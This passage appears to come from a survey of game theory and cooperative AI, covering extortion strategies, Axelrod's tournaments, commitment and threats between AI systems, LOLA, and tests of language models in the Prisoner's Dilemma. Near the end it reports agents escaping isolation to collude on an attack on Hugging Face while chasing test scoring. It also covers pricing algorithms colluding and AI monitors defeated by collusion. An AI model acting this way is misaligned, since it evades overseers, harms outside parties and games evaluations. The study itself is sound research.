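Stewart and Plotkin studied generous zero-determinant strategies, the opposite of extortionate ones. If the partner averages less than the full 3 points, the generous player falls short by more. With a factor of 3, its shortfall is three times its partner's, so if the partner averages 2.8, the generous player averages 2.4. It never outscores its partner, but two such players get 3 each, and a partner gains nothing by withholding cooperation. In all but very small populations, evolution favoured the most robust of these strategies, and the simulated populations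 spent over 100 times as long near them as chance would predict.

### Do people give in?

Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, had 60 German biology students each play 60 rounds against one of four computer programs, two extortionate and two generous. The students didn't know that their opponent was a program. They would have earned the most by always cooperating, whichever program they faced.

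The extortionate programs outscored their human partners, as the theory requires, but the generous programs earned over 18 per cent more than the extortionate ones. People cooperated in 34 per cent of rounds against extortion and 68 per cent against generosity. The strongly extortionate program averaged 1.92 points a round, far below the 3.73 it would have got from a fully cooperative partner. In the last ten rounds, a third of the people facing extortion refused to cooperate at all, compared with one person in 30 facing generosity. Against strong extortion, cooperating 10 per cent less cost a student about 1.1 cents a round and the program 2.9 cents.

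These people may have been defending fairness, or they may not have had time to work out that cooperation paid. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) tested both explanations with 256 students in China, varying the length of the match and whether the students knew they were playing a computer. The extortionate program earned more than the generous one only when the match lasted 500 rounds and the students knew they were playing a computer. It then averaged 2.94 points to the generous program's 2.26, although the students cooperated with the two about equally often. In 60-round matches where the students knew, the programs earned about the same. When the students didn't know, the generous program earned more, even over 500 rounds.

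Learning alone was therefore not enough to make people submit to extortion. Apparently they also had to stop seeing the other player as treating them unfairly. Even then, extortion averaged slightly less over the whole match than the 3 points a round that mutual cooperation earns, though it averaged 3.13 in the last 60 rounds.

People also try extortion on one another. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that they succeeded only in games where extortion was part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, the attempts made cooperation break down. Extortion is easier for a player who has power over the partner. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, one player could have the other replaced. Thirteen of the 29 players with this power behaved extortionately. They earned 27.1 cents on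 average and their partners earned 16.1, while the other 16 players with this power earned 22.1.

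## What did cooperative AI take from these works?

Press and Dyson's extortioner scored highest against simple programs that adjusted their play to raise their own scores. Many learning programs work in much the same way, so their builders have reason to study bargaining and reciprocity. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) gave this work a name and a research programme. Seven of its eight authors worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The paper cites *The Strategy of Conflict* among the works showing that behaviour depends on how far the players' interests agree.

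Dafoe and colleagues also complain, much as Schelling did about game theory, that their field has concentrated on pure conflict. AI's best-known multi-player successes came in chess, go, poker and other games where one side's gain is the other's loss. When they analysed citations, they found that 10 to 15 per cent of machine-learning papers' references to multi-agent research were to work on pure conflict, compared with 2 per cent in economics. Yet pure conflict is rare. If two players have two moves each and rank the four outcomes without ties, there are 144 different games, and in the overwhelming majority the players have some interest in common.

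Dafoe and colleagues separate cooperative AI from alignment, the problem of making an AI system want what its user wants. They call alignment a "vertical" problem, because the user's wishes take priority over the machine's. Cooperative AI deals mainly with "horizontal" problems between parties whose wishes all count.

### Simulated societies

Dafoe and colleagues also list Axelrod and Hamilton's 1981 paper and Schelling's 1971 model of segregation among the early simulations of interacting agents. In Schelling's model, two kinds of people occupy some of the squares on a board, and anyone with too few neighbours of their own kind moves to an empty square. The model is simple enough to run by hand with coins.

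Suppose people are content if at least three of their eight neighbours are like them. If the two kinds alternate like the colours of a chessboard, everyone away from the edge has four such neighbours and doesn't want to move. But if a few people leave at random, some of those who remain fall below three and move too. Each move takes a neighbour away from the people left behind and may bring an unwelcome one to the people at the new location. The board usually ends up divided into large blocks of one kind, although everyone would have been content in a mixed neighbourhood.

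*Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) makes a similar point about machines. In its example, two AI agents provide a service together, and each chooses a quality from 0 to 7 for its part. The service is only as good as the worse part, and people care only about the quality of the service. Each agent's payoff is the quality of the service plus a bonus of 4 if its part is the worse one, or 2 if the parts are equally good.

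If both agents choose 7, each gets 9. If one drops to 6, it gets 10, the other then does best to drop to 5, and so on. The only equilibrium is for both to choose 0, which gives each agent 2 and leaves people with a worthless service. The result would be the same on a longer scale of qualities, where the bonus could be a tiny fraction of what is at stake. So making each agent care about almost exactly the right thing is not enough to ensure a good outcome.

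### Understanding and communication

Dafoe and colleagues organise the field around four capabilities: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions.

Understanding means predicting what others will do, often by working out what they want and believe. Dafoe and colleagues illustrate this with tit for tat and take their explanation of why it works from Axelrod, including his point that opponents can easily understand it. Their discussion of beliefs about beliefs addresses the same problem as Schelling's example of the couple in the department store, though it draws on psychology and philosophy. The newer part is software that infers people's preferences from their behaviour.

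One of their games shows how a lack of understanding can prevent cooperation. Row and Column each choose problem C or D, and Row wants to work on the same problem as Column. Column prefers C whatever Row does, so if Row knows this, both choose C and get 1. But Row also gets 1 if both choose D, and gets −0.1 by choosing C alone. If Row doesn't know Column's preference and thinks there is more than a 48 per cent chance that Column will choose D, Row chooses D and gets 0, because Column still chooses C.

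Understanding can also undermine cooperation. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with a known last round, cooperation unravels only if the players can reason back from that round to the first. According to Dafoe and colleagues, they can't complete this reasoning if they know the length of the game, know that the other knows it, and so on, for fewer levels than there are rounds.

Cooperative AI took less from Schelling and Axelrod on communication. Schelling's puzzles were about people who could not talk, and Axelrod's programs could communicate only through their moves. The theory of when to believe what others say comes mostly from economists of the 1970s and 1980s, and the idea that speakers need shared background knowledge comes from linguistics. AI adds machine translation, languages that programs invent among themselves, and cryptography that lets someone use data for one purpose without seeing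 the rest of it.

Dafoe and colleagues argue that talking solves the stag hunt, because a player who says "stag" and is believed does best by hunting the stag. This works with their payoffs, since a hare hunter gets 0 whatever the other player does and so gains nothing by lying. But with Myerson's payoffs, even a player who plans to be aggressive does better if the other is friendly, so players would say "friendly" whatever they planned to do. The game theorist Robert Aumann raised this objection in 1990. Talk may still help people coordinate, but a listener can't treat the announcement as proof of what the speaker will do.

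### Commitment

The third capability, commitment, is closest to Schelling's work. Dafoe and colleagues distinguish "hard" devices that remove an option, such as burning one's boats, from "soft" ones that penalize it, such as the house buyer's bet. They also separate unconditional commitments from conditional ones, which include Schelling's threats and promises. Yet this part of the paper does not cite him. It relies mainly on Fearon and other political scientists, who had by then turned the idea of commitment into a general explanation of why cooperation fails.

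Cooperative AI research adds a distinction between commitments that one party can make alone and those that take effect only if several parties agree, such as contracts. Parties can also get the same result by each making a conditional promise. Under the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, for example, each participating American state promises to give its electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote, but only once enough other states have made the same promise.

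The new part is the technology. Software can carry out a contract automatically, secure hardware can prove which program a machine is running, and programs may be able to read one another's code before they act.

Reputation and repeated play can also support commitments. Dafoe and colleagues mistakenly cite tit for tat as an example of a subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning one that passes Selten's test. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that it fails. Suppose that w is 0.9 and Column has just defected by mistake. If both then follow tit for tat, Row punishes Column and they take turns defecting, so Row gets 26.3 points. Row would get 30 by letting the defection pass, and so would rather not carry out the threat to retaliate.

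Conitzer and Oesterheld instead use "grim trigger", the unforgiving strategy that Friedman entered in Axelrod's first tournament. It passes the test because neither player gains by cooperating alone once both expect endless defection.

### Institutions and the norms game

Dafoe and colleagues use "institutions" to cover conventions such as driving on one side of the road, norms that people enforce informally, and formal bodies with rules. Schelling's focal points help explain conventions, and Axelrod's reciprocity can work as a norm between two people. Most of the theory of formal institutions comes from other work, such as Kenneth Arrow's on voting and William Vickrey's on auctions. The new proposal is to have AI systems design the rules while people decide what the rules should achieve.

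Enforcing a norm in a group is harder than retaliating against a partner. Axelrod studied this problem in *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986). Dafoe and colleagues don't cite the paper, but its simulations are an early example of the kind they recommend.

In Axelrod's norms game, 20 players each get four chances to defect. A player who defects gains 3 points, and each of the others loses 1. Each chance comes with a random probability that any given player will see the defection. A player has two traits: boldness, the highest risk of being seen that it will accept, and vengefulness, the chance that it punishes a defection it sees. When a player punishes a defector, the defector loses 9 points and the punisher loses 2. High scorers leave more offspring, with occasional mutations.

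Axelrod ran the simulation five times for 100 generations. One run produced a partial norm against defection, with moderate vengefulness and little boldness. Two ended with little of either trait, and in the other two boldness was high and hardly anyone punished. Punishing a defector benefits everyone, but the punisher loses 2 points, so players who leave punishment to others do better.

Axelrod then added a "metanorm", under which players could also punish anyone who saw a defection and did not punish it. The norm now held in all five runs. Suppose average vengefulness is one-half and the chance of being seen is S. Ignoring a defection saves 2 points, but each of the 18 other players may notice and take away 9 points, for an expected loss of 18 × S × ½ × 9, or 81S. Ignoring a defection therefore gains points on average only if S is below about 2.5 per cent.

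This result depends on an assumption, which Axelrod acknowledged, that each player has a single level of vengefulness towards both defectors and those who don't punish them. Players also lose 2 points when they punish someone in the second group, and nobody punishes them if they don't. If the two kinds of vengefulness could evolve separately, players might stop enforcing the metanorm and then the norm itself.

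In 2005 José Manuel Galán and Luis Izquierdo re-implemented Axelrod's metanorm model and found that they could get the opposite result by running the simulation for longer, slightly changing some parameters, or replacing arbitrary assumptions. Axelrod's five runs of 100 generations had been too few and too short. The metanorm is still a useful idea about how a group might enforce a rule, but his simulation is weak evidence that it would work.

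In 2020, Raphael Köster and colleagues reported a different idea about enforcement, based on simulated foragers that learned which berries to eat and whom to punish. A taboo on poisonous berries helped the foragers because the poison took effect too late for them to connect the harm with the berries. Adding a taboo on a harmless berry made them learn to enforce and obey the rules faster and more reliably, because it gave them more practice at punishing.

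### Threats between advanced AI systems

Clifton's research agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020), appeared eleven months before Dafoe and colleagues' paper and borrows from Schelling more openly. Clifton wrote it for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing very bad outcomes from AI. He asks how powerful AI systems could avoid destructive conflict, citing Schelling on how to make threats credible and Fearon on why rational parties fight. He expects machines to differ from people in how well they can make binding commitments, alter themselves and predict one another.

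One danger Clifton describes is a "commitment race", a term he takes from the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In Clifton's version of Chicken, if only one player commits, that player gains 1 and the other loses 1. If both commit, each loses 10. When they choose independently, there is an equilibrium in which each commits with probability 0.1. Both then commit one time in a hundred, and each loses 0.1 on average.

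Clifton suggests a more careful commitment to carry out the threat only if the other side refuses a particular division of the prize. If both sides name the same division, neither has to carry out its threat. But they may have different ideas of what is fair, which brings back Schelling's problem of finding a focal point. Clifton says the proposal is brittle for this reason and suggests that the parties could instead commit to a bargaining procedure.

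Transparency can help or hurt. A country that watches its rival closely may discover a doomsday device before it is finished. But a driver in a game of chicken has more reason to throw away the steering wheel if the other driver can see it happen.

Clifton also describes the researcher Tobias Baumann's proposal for making threats less harmful. The target adopts a "surrogate goal", something it doesn't really value but will act as if it does when threatened. The table lists the target's real payoff first and the threatener's second.

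| | Threat to the real goal | Threat to the surrogate goal | No threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target gives in | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| Target refuses | −10, −2 | 0, −1.9 | 0, 0 |

The threatener gives up slightly less by threatening the surrogate goal, so it has no reason to threaten the real one. Suppose the target refuses one threat in ten. With a threat to the real goal, the target loses 5.5 on average and the threatener gains 4.3. With a threat to the surrogate, the target loses 4.5 and the threatener gains 4.31. The target is better off, and the threatener has hardly any more reason to make threats than before.

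This resembles Schelling's advice to bargain through an agent with different incentives, but the aim is to limit the damage instead of winning a better price. The difficulty is credibility, because the target loses nothing by refusing when only the surrogate is at risk. A threatener may therefore expect more refusals and go back to threatening the real goal. The target might also adopt a second surrogate to protect the first, and so on, each time giving the threatener a little more reason to make threats.

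Another proposal deals with a prize that the parties can't divide. If the two states in the earlier example of Fearon's argument could not split their territory, they could let a trusted computer simulation decide who gets it, with the same odds as a war. They would then expect 60 and 40 instead of 50 and 30. But the state that loses the simulated war gets nothing, and could still expect to gain something from a real one. The simulation therefore only helps states that can already commit to accepting the result.

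### What the field works on now

These lines of work have since become connected. The 2020 paper inspired the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research in the field, according to *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, a summary by GovAI, the research centre where Dafoe worked. Conitzer and Oesterheld thank the foundation for its support. In a talk about their laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, Conitzer (2023) described its subject as "tragedies of algorithmic interaction".

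Some of this work makes Schelling's ideas more exact. In "disarmament games", which Yuan Deng and Conitzer introduced in 2017, players take turns giving up options before they play. Each has to check that the other has given up an option before giving up more, much as Schelling's two donors pay in instalments. Deng and Conitzer proved that it is computationally hard in general to determine whether such a process can reach a good outcome. But if the players can also give up particular ways of randomising between moves, they can always reach cooperation. This might suit programs, because a programmer can add code that rules out those strategies.

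Other work tests how reliably reciprocity sustains cooperation in larger groups. Catherine Moon and Conitzer modelled players on a social network who hear from their contacts about defections and can also punish the defector. As conditions gradually worsened, the set of players who could sustain cooperation went abruptly from everyone to no one.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) is the foundation's own overview. Its 44 authors include Clifton, Conitzer, Oesterheld and three who worked on the 2020 paper. It sorts failures into miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to cooperate; conflict, where agents with different goals fail to cooperate; and collusion, where agents cooperate when people want them to compete. Schelling's puzzles and threats cover much of the first two, and the price-fixing firms in Axelrod's book are an example of the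 third.

They also name seven conditions that make failures more likely. Two of these, hidden information and weak commitments, come from the theory of bargaining and war, and a third, selection pressures, recalls Axelrod and Hamilton's evolving populations. Others have more to do with engineering and the study of complex systems. These include errors that spread through networks, feedback loops, and groups that acquire abilities or goals their members lack.

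Hammond and colleagues note that developers usually test AI systems one at a time, although the systems will soon interact. They want developers to test groups of agents for collusion and manipulation, and researchers to build secure ways for agents to make deals. The field has begun to do this in work such as *Colosseum* (2026), which is about auditing groups of cooperating agents for collusion. Policy work has also started, including the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*, which came out of a 2026 workshop with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank.

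Hammond and colleagues include limiting agents' power to commit among their research topics, whereas Schelling mostly asked how a bargainer could acquire that power. Clifton observes that societies already restrict it, since the law doesn't usually let people arrange to be jailed if they fail to carry out a threat.

### When cooperation harms others

All four of these works warn that cooperation, or the skills behind it, can be harmful. Dafoe and colleagues first discuss harm to people outside the cooperating group. Criminals cooperate better when an online market lets them rate one another, and bidders in an auction can cooperate at the seller's expense. Conitzer and Oesterheld mention pricing algorithms that may learn to keep prices high, and add that some plans for AI safety need AI systems to compete. For example, a plan that relies on one system to expose another's mistakes fails if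 the two collude.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills cooperated with one another to break into an outside company, Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. According to METR, the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored.

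Cooperative skills can also help an agent coerce others. Knowing what someone wants makes it easier to find a deal, but also to find a threat that will hurt. An agent that can bind itself to a promise can usually bind itself to a threat. Clifton notes that research like his own might make threats more effective. He adds that naively applying idealised models of rationality may do more harm than good, as critics say happened with some Cold War strategy.

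But coercion isn't always bad. Tit for tat, the metanorm and ordinary contracts all depend on punishment, so researchers can't simply remove the ability to punish and keep the cooperation.

Dafoe and colleagues nevertheless think that large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill are probably good on balance. By definition, such gains help the people who cooperate, and any harm to others is a side effect. They also expect gains in coercive skill to cancel out, as when two chess players both take lessons. Finally, they point out that, from single cells to states, larger cooperative groups have tended to replace smaller ones.

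The second argument is the weakest. If the buyer and seller of Schelling's house learn to commit themselves, they may commit to incompatible prices and lose the sale. Two governments that become skilled at brinkmanship may run a greater risk of war than two that are bad at it. Dafoe and colleagues reply that nuclear powers have been more careful with one another, and they admit that the argument works best where coercion moves wealth around without destroying any. The first argument depends on who gets the skills. In Axelrod's town of Greens and Blues, everyone cooperates within their own group, but the smaller group still does much worse.

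Dafoe and colleagues suggest looking for skills that help cooperation more than coercion. One candidate is the ability to make commitments that take effect only when every party agrees, since nobody would consent to being threatened. A cartel could still use such commitments against its customers, who are not parties to the agreement.

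## Do learning machines and language models reciprocate?

Entrants in Axelrod's tournaments decided in advance how their programs would respond to a defection. Developers of most modern AI systems don't specify this. Some systems learn to play by trial and error, while language models choose moves based on what they learned from human writing and later training. Neither process guarantees that a system will reward cooperation and punish defection, so researchers have had to test for this.

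### Why two learners end up defecting

A reinforcement learner tries actions, gets a numerical reward for each, and gradually shifts towards the ones that bring the highest rewards. The simplest way to put two of them in a game is to let each treat the other as a fixed part of its surroundings. Researchers call such a program a naive learner.

Suppose two naive learners play the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma with the standard payoffs, and each starts by cooperating half the time whatever the other does. Each earns 1.5 points on average when it cooperates and 3 when it defects, so both learn to defect more often. Once both cooperate only a tenth of the time, cooperating earns 0.3 and defecting 1.4, so they continue to learn to defect.

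Cooperation benefits a learner only if its partner responds to it. A naive learner can therefore learn to cooperate with a partner that already plays tit for tat, but when two naive learners start together, neither has a responsive partner. Downing's program went wrong in a similar way in Axelrod's first tournament, because it started with the assumption that its opponents would not react.

### Taking the other player's learning into account

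*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) proposed a method, LOLA, in which a learner accounts for how its own strategy will affect what the other player learns next.

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that define Row's and Column's strategies, and V₁ and V₂ their expected payoffs. A naive Row changes θ₁ in whatever direction raises V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA Row tries to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ is the step that Column is about to take as it learns. If Column is a naive learner with learning rate η, then Δθ₂ = η × ∂V₂/∂θ₂. This step depends on Row's strategy, which adds an extra term to Row's own learning rule:

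η × (∂V₁/∂θ₂) × (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂)

The first bracket is how much Row gains when Column's strategy shifts. The second is how much a change in Row's strategy alters the direction in which Column learns.

A small example shows why this leads towards tit for tat. Suppose Row cooperates with probability a after Column cooperated and b after Column defected, while Column cooperates with probability q regardless of what Row did. Over a long match, Row cooperates in a share x = b + (a − b)q of the rounds, and Column averages 1 + 4x − q − qx points per round. If a, b and q all start at one-half, Column's payoff falls as q rises, at a rate of 1.5, so Column learns to defect. If a were 3/4 and b were 1/4, with q still at one-half, Column's payoff would rise with q at a rate of 0.25, and Column would learn to cooperate more.

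A naive Row never reaches that point. Lowering either a or b brings an immediate gain at a rate of 0.75, so it lowers both. LOLA's extra term adds 10.5η to the gradient for a and subtracts 14η from the gradient for b. With η at 0.1, Row raises a instead, and lowers b faster than a naive Row would. It becomes more likely to return cooperation and less likely to overlook defection, because LOLA takes into account how these changes affect what Column learns.

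Foerster and colleagues used payoffs of −1 each for mutual cooperation and −2 each for mutual defection. When only one player defected, the defector got 0 and the cooperator got −3. They discounted future rounds by a factor of 0.96, equivalent to a w of 0.96. They ran each pairing 50 times, either calculating the effect of each change in strategy exactly or having the programs estimate it from play.

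| How both players learn | Chance of playing tit for tat | Average points a round |
|---|---|---|
| Naive, exact | 20.8% | −1.98 |
| LOLA, exact | 81.0% | −1.06 |
| Naive, estimated | 20.0% | −1.98 |
| LOLA, estimated | 66.4% | −1.17 |

The 20 per cent for naive learners doesn't mean that a fifth of them cooperated, since they scored almost exactly what constant defectors would.

When a LOLA player met a naive one, it averaged −1.28 and the naive player −1.54. Both did better than the −2 of mutual defection, LOLA by 0.72 and the naive player by only 0.46, which resembles a mild form of Press and Dyson's extortion. The naive player would have done better by switching to LOLA, because two LOLA players averaged −1.04 each. A more elaborate learner that expected its opponent to use LOLA got only −1.17 against a LOLA player. Foerster and colleagues took this as a sign that the method doesn't set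 off an arms race, although they had not tried opponents that search more widely for a weakness.

They also tested LOLA in a game where cooperation takes more than one move. A red player and a blue player walk around a grid picking up coins. A player gets 1 point for any coin, but if it is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. If both players take every coin they can, each averages zero. Naive learners did this, whereas about 80 per cent of the coins that LOLA players took were their own colour. That share fell to about 60 per cent when each player had to infer the other's strategy from its behaviour instead of reading it directly.

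### After LOLA

When two LOLA players meet, each wrongly assumes that the other is naive. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", because each player expects to shape the other without having to adapt in turn. Its method makes the players' assumptions about each other consistent. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) addresses a different weakness: two neural networks that behave identically can still learn differently under LOLA because their parameters differ. *LOQA* (2024) avoids simulating the other player's learning. It assumes that the other player tends to choose moves it expects to bring high rewards, and works out how to change those expectations.

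More recent work uses the kind of network that underlies language models. In 2025 Marta Emili García Segura and colleagues showed that language-model agents can also shape one another's learning. In the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, their agents steered opponents into exploitable outcomes. In the stag hunt, they improved the result for both players. In 2026 Marissa Weis and colleagues trained networks against a varied set of partners, without building in any theory of how those partners learn. The networks learned to adapt to a partner within a single match. Adapting made them open to extortion, and because each could then pressure the other, they ended up cooperating.

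The ability to influence another learner can therefore produce either reciprocity or exploitation, apparently depending on whether the other learner has the same ability.

### Programs that learn to keep prices high

Reciprocity between sellers can harm their customers. In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues had simple reinforcement learners set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. The programs could see the previous period's prices but could not communicate. They learned to charge prices above the competitive level.

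To find out what kept prices up, Calvano's team forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program cut its price in response, and after a short price war both gradually returned to the high price. The first program usually lost more in the price war than it had gained from the cut. The programs had learned to punish a price cut and then resume cooperating, as a sensible reciprocator would.

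These were naive learners, so naive learning doesn't always end in mutual defection. The outcome probably differed because Calvano's programs kept a separate estimate of what each price would earn after each combination of past prices, and experimented at random for a very long time, which gave them many chances to find punishments that worked. They needed hundreds of thousands of simulated periods, far longer than a real firm could keep losing money. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin later argued that programs can also get stuck at high prices because they have explored too little, in which case there may be no punishment.

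Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer reported in 2024 that pricing agents built on GPT-4 quickly arrived at high prices without long practice or instructions to collude. Small, apparently harmless changes to the wording of the agents' instructions considerably affected how high prices went. They traced part of the effect to the agents' concern about starting a price war, which also keeps human cartels together.

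### GPT-4 and the partner who defects once

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had five models play ten rounds against one another and against some simple programs, and announced the number of rounds beforehand. Each player got 8 points if both cooperated and 5 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 10 and the other player got nothing.

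Llama 2 never defected, while Claude 2 defected in 80 to 90 per cent of rounds against every opponent. GPT-4 looked more like a reciprocator, cooperating throughout with an unconditional cooperator and defecting in nine rounds out of ten against a constant defector.

But when GPT-4 met a program that defected in the first round and cooperated from then on, it defected in all nine remaining rounds. It scored 90 points and the program scored 10. This play is closer to grim trigger, which never forgives a defection, than to exploitation. GPT-4 did earn more than the 72 points it would have got by forgiving at once, but it kept cooperating with the unconditional cooperator, earning 80 points when constant defection would have earned 100.

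The result held when Akata and colleagues changed the labels, the order of the options and the story around the game. But when they told GPT-4 that the other player sometimes made mistakes, it went back to cooperating, much as the people at Harvard became more patient in noisy games. When they instead told it that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate, GPT-4 defected in every round. So it could use information about the other player, and how it did so depended on what the prompt suggested.

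GPT-4 also failed to take turns. In a game where each player preferred a different one of two meeting points, it kept choosing its own favourite against a program that alternated between them. When asked to predict the program's next move, GPT-4 predicted the alternation correctly from the fifth round on, but it didn't act on this until the researchers had it make a prediction before each choice. In a test with 195 people, this extra step slightly increased mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma but made no clear difference to people's scores.

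Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 did not change its play in the last round or when they varied w, the chance of another round. This matters for Axelrod's theory, in which cooperation depends on w.

### Varying the shadow of the future

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) tested the effect of w, the chance that a match continues after each round. Its main tournaments used the standard payoffs and had 24 players, two copies each of ten classical strategies and two language models. The prompt stated the chance that the match would end after each round. After every phase, strategies that scored well gained copies and the others lost them.

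Tit for tat can sustain cooperation only if w is at least 2/3, and grim trigger only if w is at least 1/2, so good players should cooperate in the first two rows of this table and defect in the third.

| w | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 85% | 88% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 87% |
| 0.25 | 2% | 96% |

Gemini followed the theory. GPT-4o mini did the opposite at the end. One of its explanations included the 75 per cent chance that the match would end, followed by a decision to cooperate because this "could foster trust". Selection had removed GPT-4o mini by the third phase, and Gemini came to make up more than two-thirds of the population.

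How the models responded to the previous round is better evidence of reciprocity than how often they cooperated overall. The next table shows how often each model cooperated after each outcome, as a percentage, first in the main tournament with w at 0.9 and then in a separate tournament where three language models played together. The last two rows show two classical strategies for comparison.

| Player | Both cooperated | Only the partner defected | Only the player defected | Both defected |
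|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 99 | 16 | 33 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99 | 3 | 20 | 8 |
| GPT-4o mini, with other models | 100 | 47 | 32 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with other models | 99 | 9 | 16 | 15 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, with other models | 99 | 63 | 65 | 40 |
| Tit for tat | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Grim trigger | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the main tournament, both models were closer to grim trigger than to tit for tat. The third column shows the difference. After a round in which the partner cooperated and the model defected, tit for tat always cooperates, but the models usually defected again. This fits what Akata and colleagues saw in GPT-4.

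Claude 3 Haiku was the most forgiving, probably too forgiving. If it kept to these rates over a long match, a partner would average 2.94 points a round by always cooperating, 3.06 by always defecting and 3.08 by alternating. Against the other two models, always cooperating would be much better than always defecting. A real opponent might not gain from defecting for long, because the models saw up to 20 past moves and could respond to more than the last one.

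Payne and Alloui-Cros also read the results as evidence of which models survive evolution, but the tournaments support this reading less well. They ran each tournament only once. Because each strategy started with only two copies, it had to score about 12 per cent above the average to gain a third, so many differences in skill had no effect on the number of copies. In the tournament with these two models and a w of 0.75, the population never changed.

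### Against classical strategies, and across companies

Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, put language models into a field of 240 classical strategies. Matches either lasted 50 rounds or had a 5 per cent chance of ending after each round, again with the standard payoffs. They report that the models matched or outperformed the best classical strategies, and that they rarely defected first, retaliated when provoked and were willing to forgive.

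This result deserves little weight. The models' success is measured partly by matches won, and tit for tat comes last on that measure by design. The main text doesn't name the models, and it contradicts itself about whether they or the ten human players adapted faster when an opponent changed strategy. The reported payoffs of around 4 points can't be averages per round, because a player who cooperates in four rounds out of five can average at most 3.4.

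Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) tested newer models with a different method, which Richard Willis and colleagues introduced in 2025. Each model wrote complete strategies in words and then turned them into computer code, instead of choosing moves one at a time. It wrote 25 strategies under instructions to be aggressive, 25 under instructions to be cooperative and 25 neutral ones. The strategies played matches of 1,000 rounds with the standard payoffs. A simulated population of 12 players then evolved according to the scores, with successful types replacing unsuccessful ones until only one type remained.

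The strategies were reciprocal. GPT-5.4 Mini's cooperative strategies cooperated in every round with one another but in under 3 per cent of rounds with its aggressive ones, so the aggressive strategies averaged just over 1 point a round. The table shows how often the aggressive type took over. "Plain" prompts described the game openly, and "disguised" prompts presented it as a real situation such as a trade negotiation.

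| Model | Equal start, plain | Equal start, disguised | Aggressive majority, plain | Aggressive majority, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 5% | 12% | 32% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 12% | 22% | 46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 24% | 24% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 19% | 36% | 60% |
| If type made no difference | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% |

Zúñiga Bolívar concludes that models from all three companies have a cooperative bias, but Axelrod's theory offers a simpler explanation. In a match of 1,000 rounds, competent reciprocators do far better with one another than defectors do, so they should take over regardless of which model wrote them. The prompt also told the models which attitude to adopt, so the results show how well they write each kind of strategy, not which kind they would choose.

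When one move in ten came out wrong, aggressive takeovers became more common for every model and every prompt, as the work on noise would predict. Asking the models to criticise and rewrite their strategies also helped the aggressive players. For Claude, it raised aggressive takeovers from 12 to 59 per cent when aggressive players started in the majority.

Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, compared five small open models with data from an earlier experiment on people. Each game lasted 100 rounds, with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. People cooperated 56 per cent of the time with a fixed partner but only 28.5 per cent with changing partners, as expected if cooperation depends on meeting again. Qwen 2.5 cooperated every time in both conditions. With changing partners, Gemma's rate fell only from 93 to 88 per cent, and Phi's rose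 from 28 to 50.

Gao and Raffo ran no significance tests, and their prompt told the models to act like people with a limited ability to work out the best strategy. A model's constant cooperation with a copy of itself is also weak evidence of reciprocity, because tit for tat and unconditional cooperation produce the same moves until a player defects.

### Have the models simply read Axelrod?

Accounts of Axelrod's tournaments are almost certainly in language models' training data, and some of the models' explanations identify an opponent as a tit-for-tat player. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the models are still reasoning rather than reciting. The different companies' models were trained on much the same literature, yet they play differently, and Gemini changed its play when w changed.

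The argument is weaker than it looks, because the same books that recommend cooperation in a long game recommend defection in a short one, and the prompt included the probability that the game would end. Gemini may have applied the books' advice more thoroughly than GPT-4o mini did. Gemini's written explanations also mentioned the length of the game more often, but they don't settle the matter, since a model can produce an explanation that had little influence on its choice.

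Disguising the game is a better test, and it changes the results. Gemini 2.5 Flash's aggressive strategies took over as rarely as Claude's or GPT-5.4 Mini's with the plain prompt, but far more often with the disguised one. A model that recognises the Prisoner's Dilemma may reproduce strategies from its training data, and write less polished ones when it doesn't recognise the game. But recognition can't explain everything, because Gao and Raffo called the moves "blue" and "yellow" and never named the game, and most of their models still cooperated more than people do.

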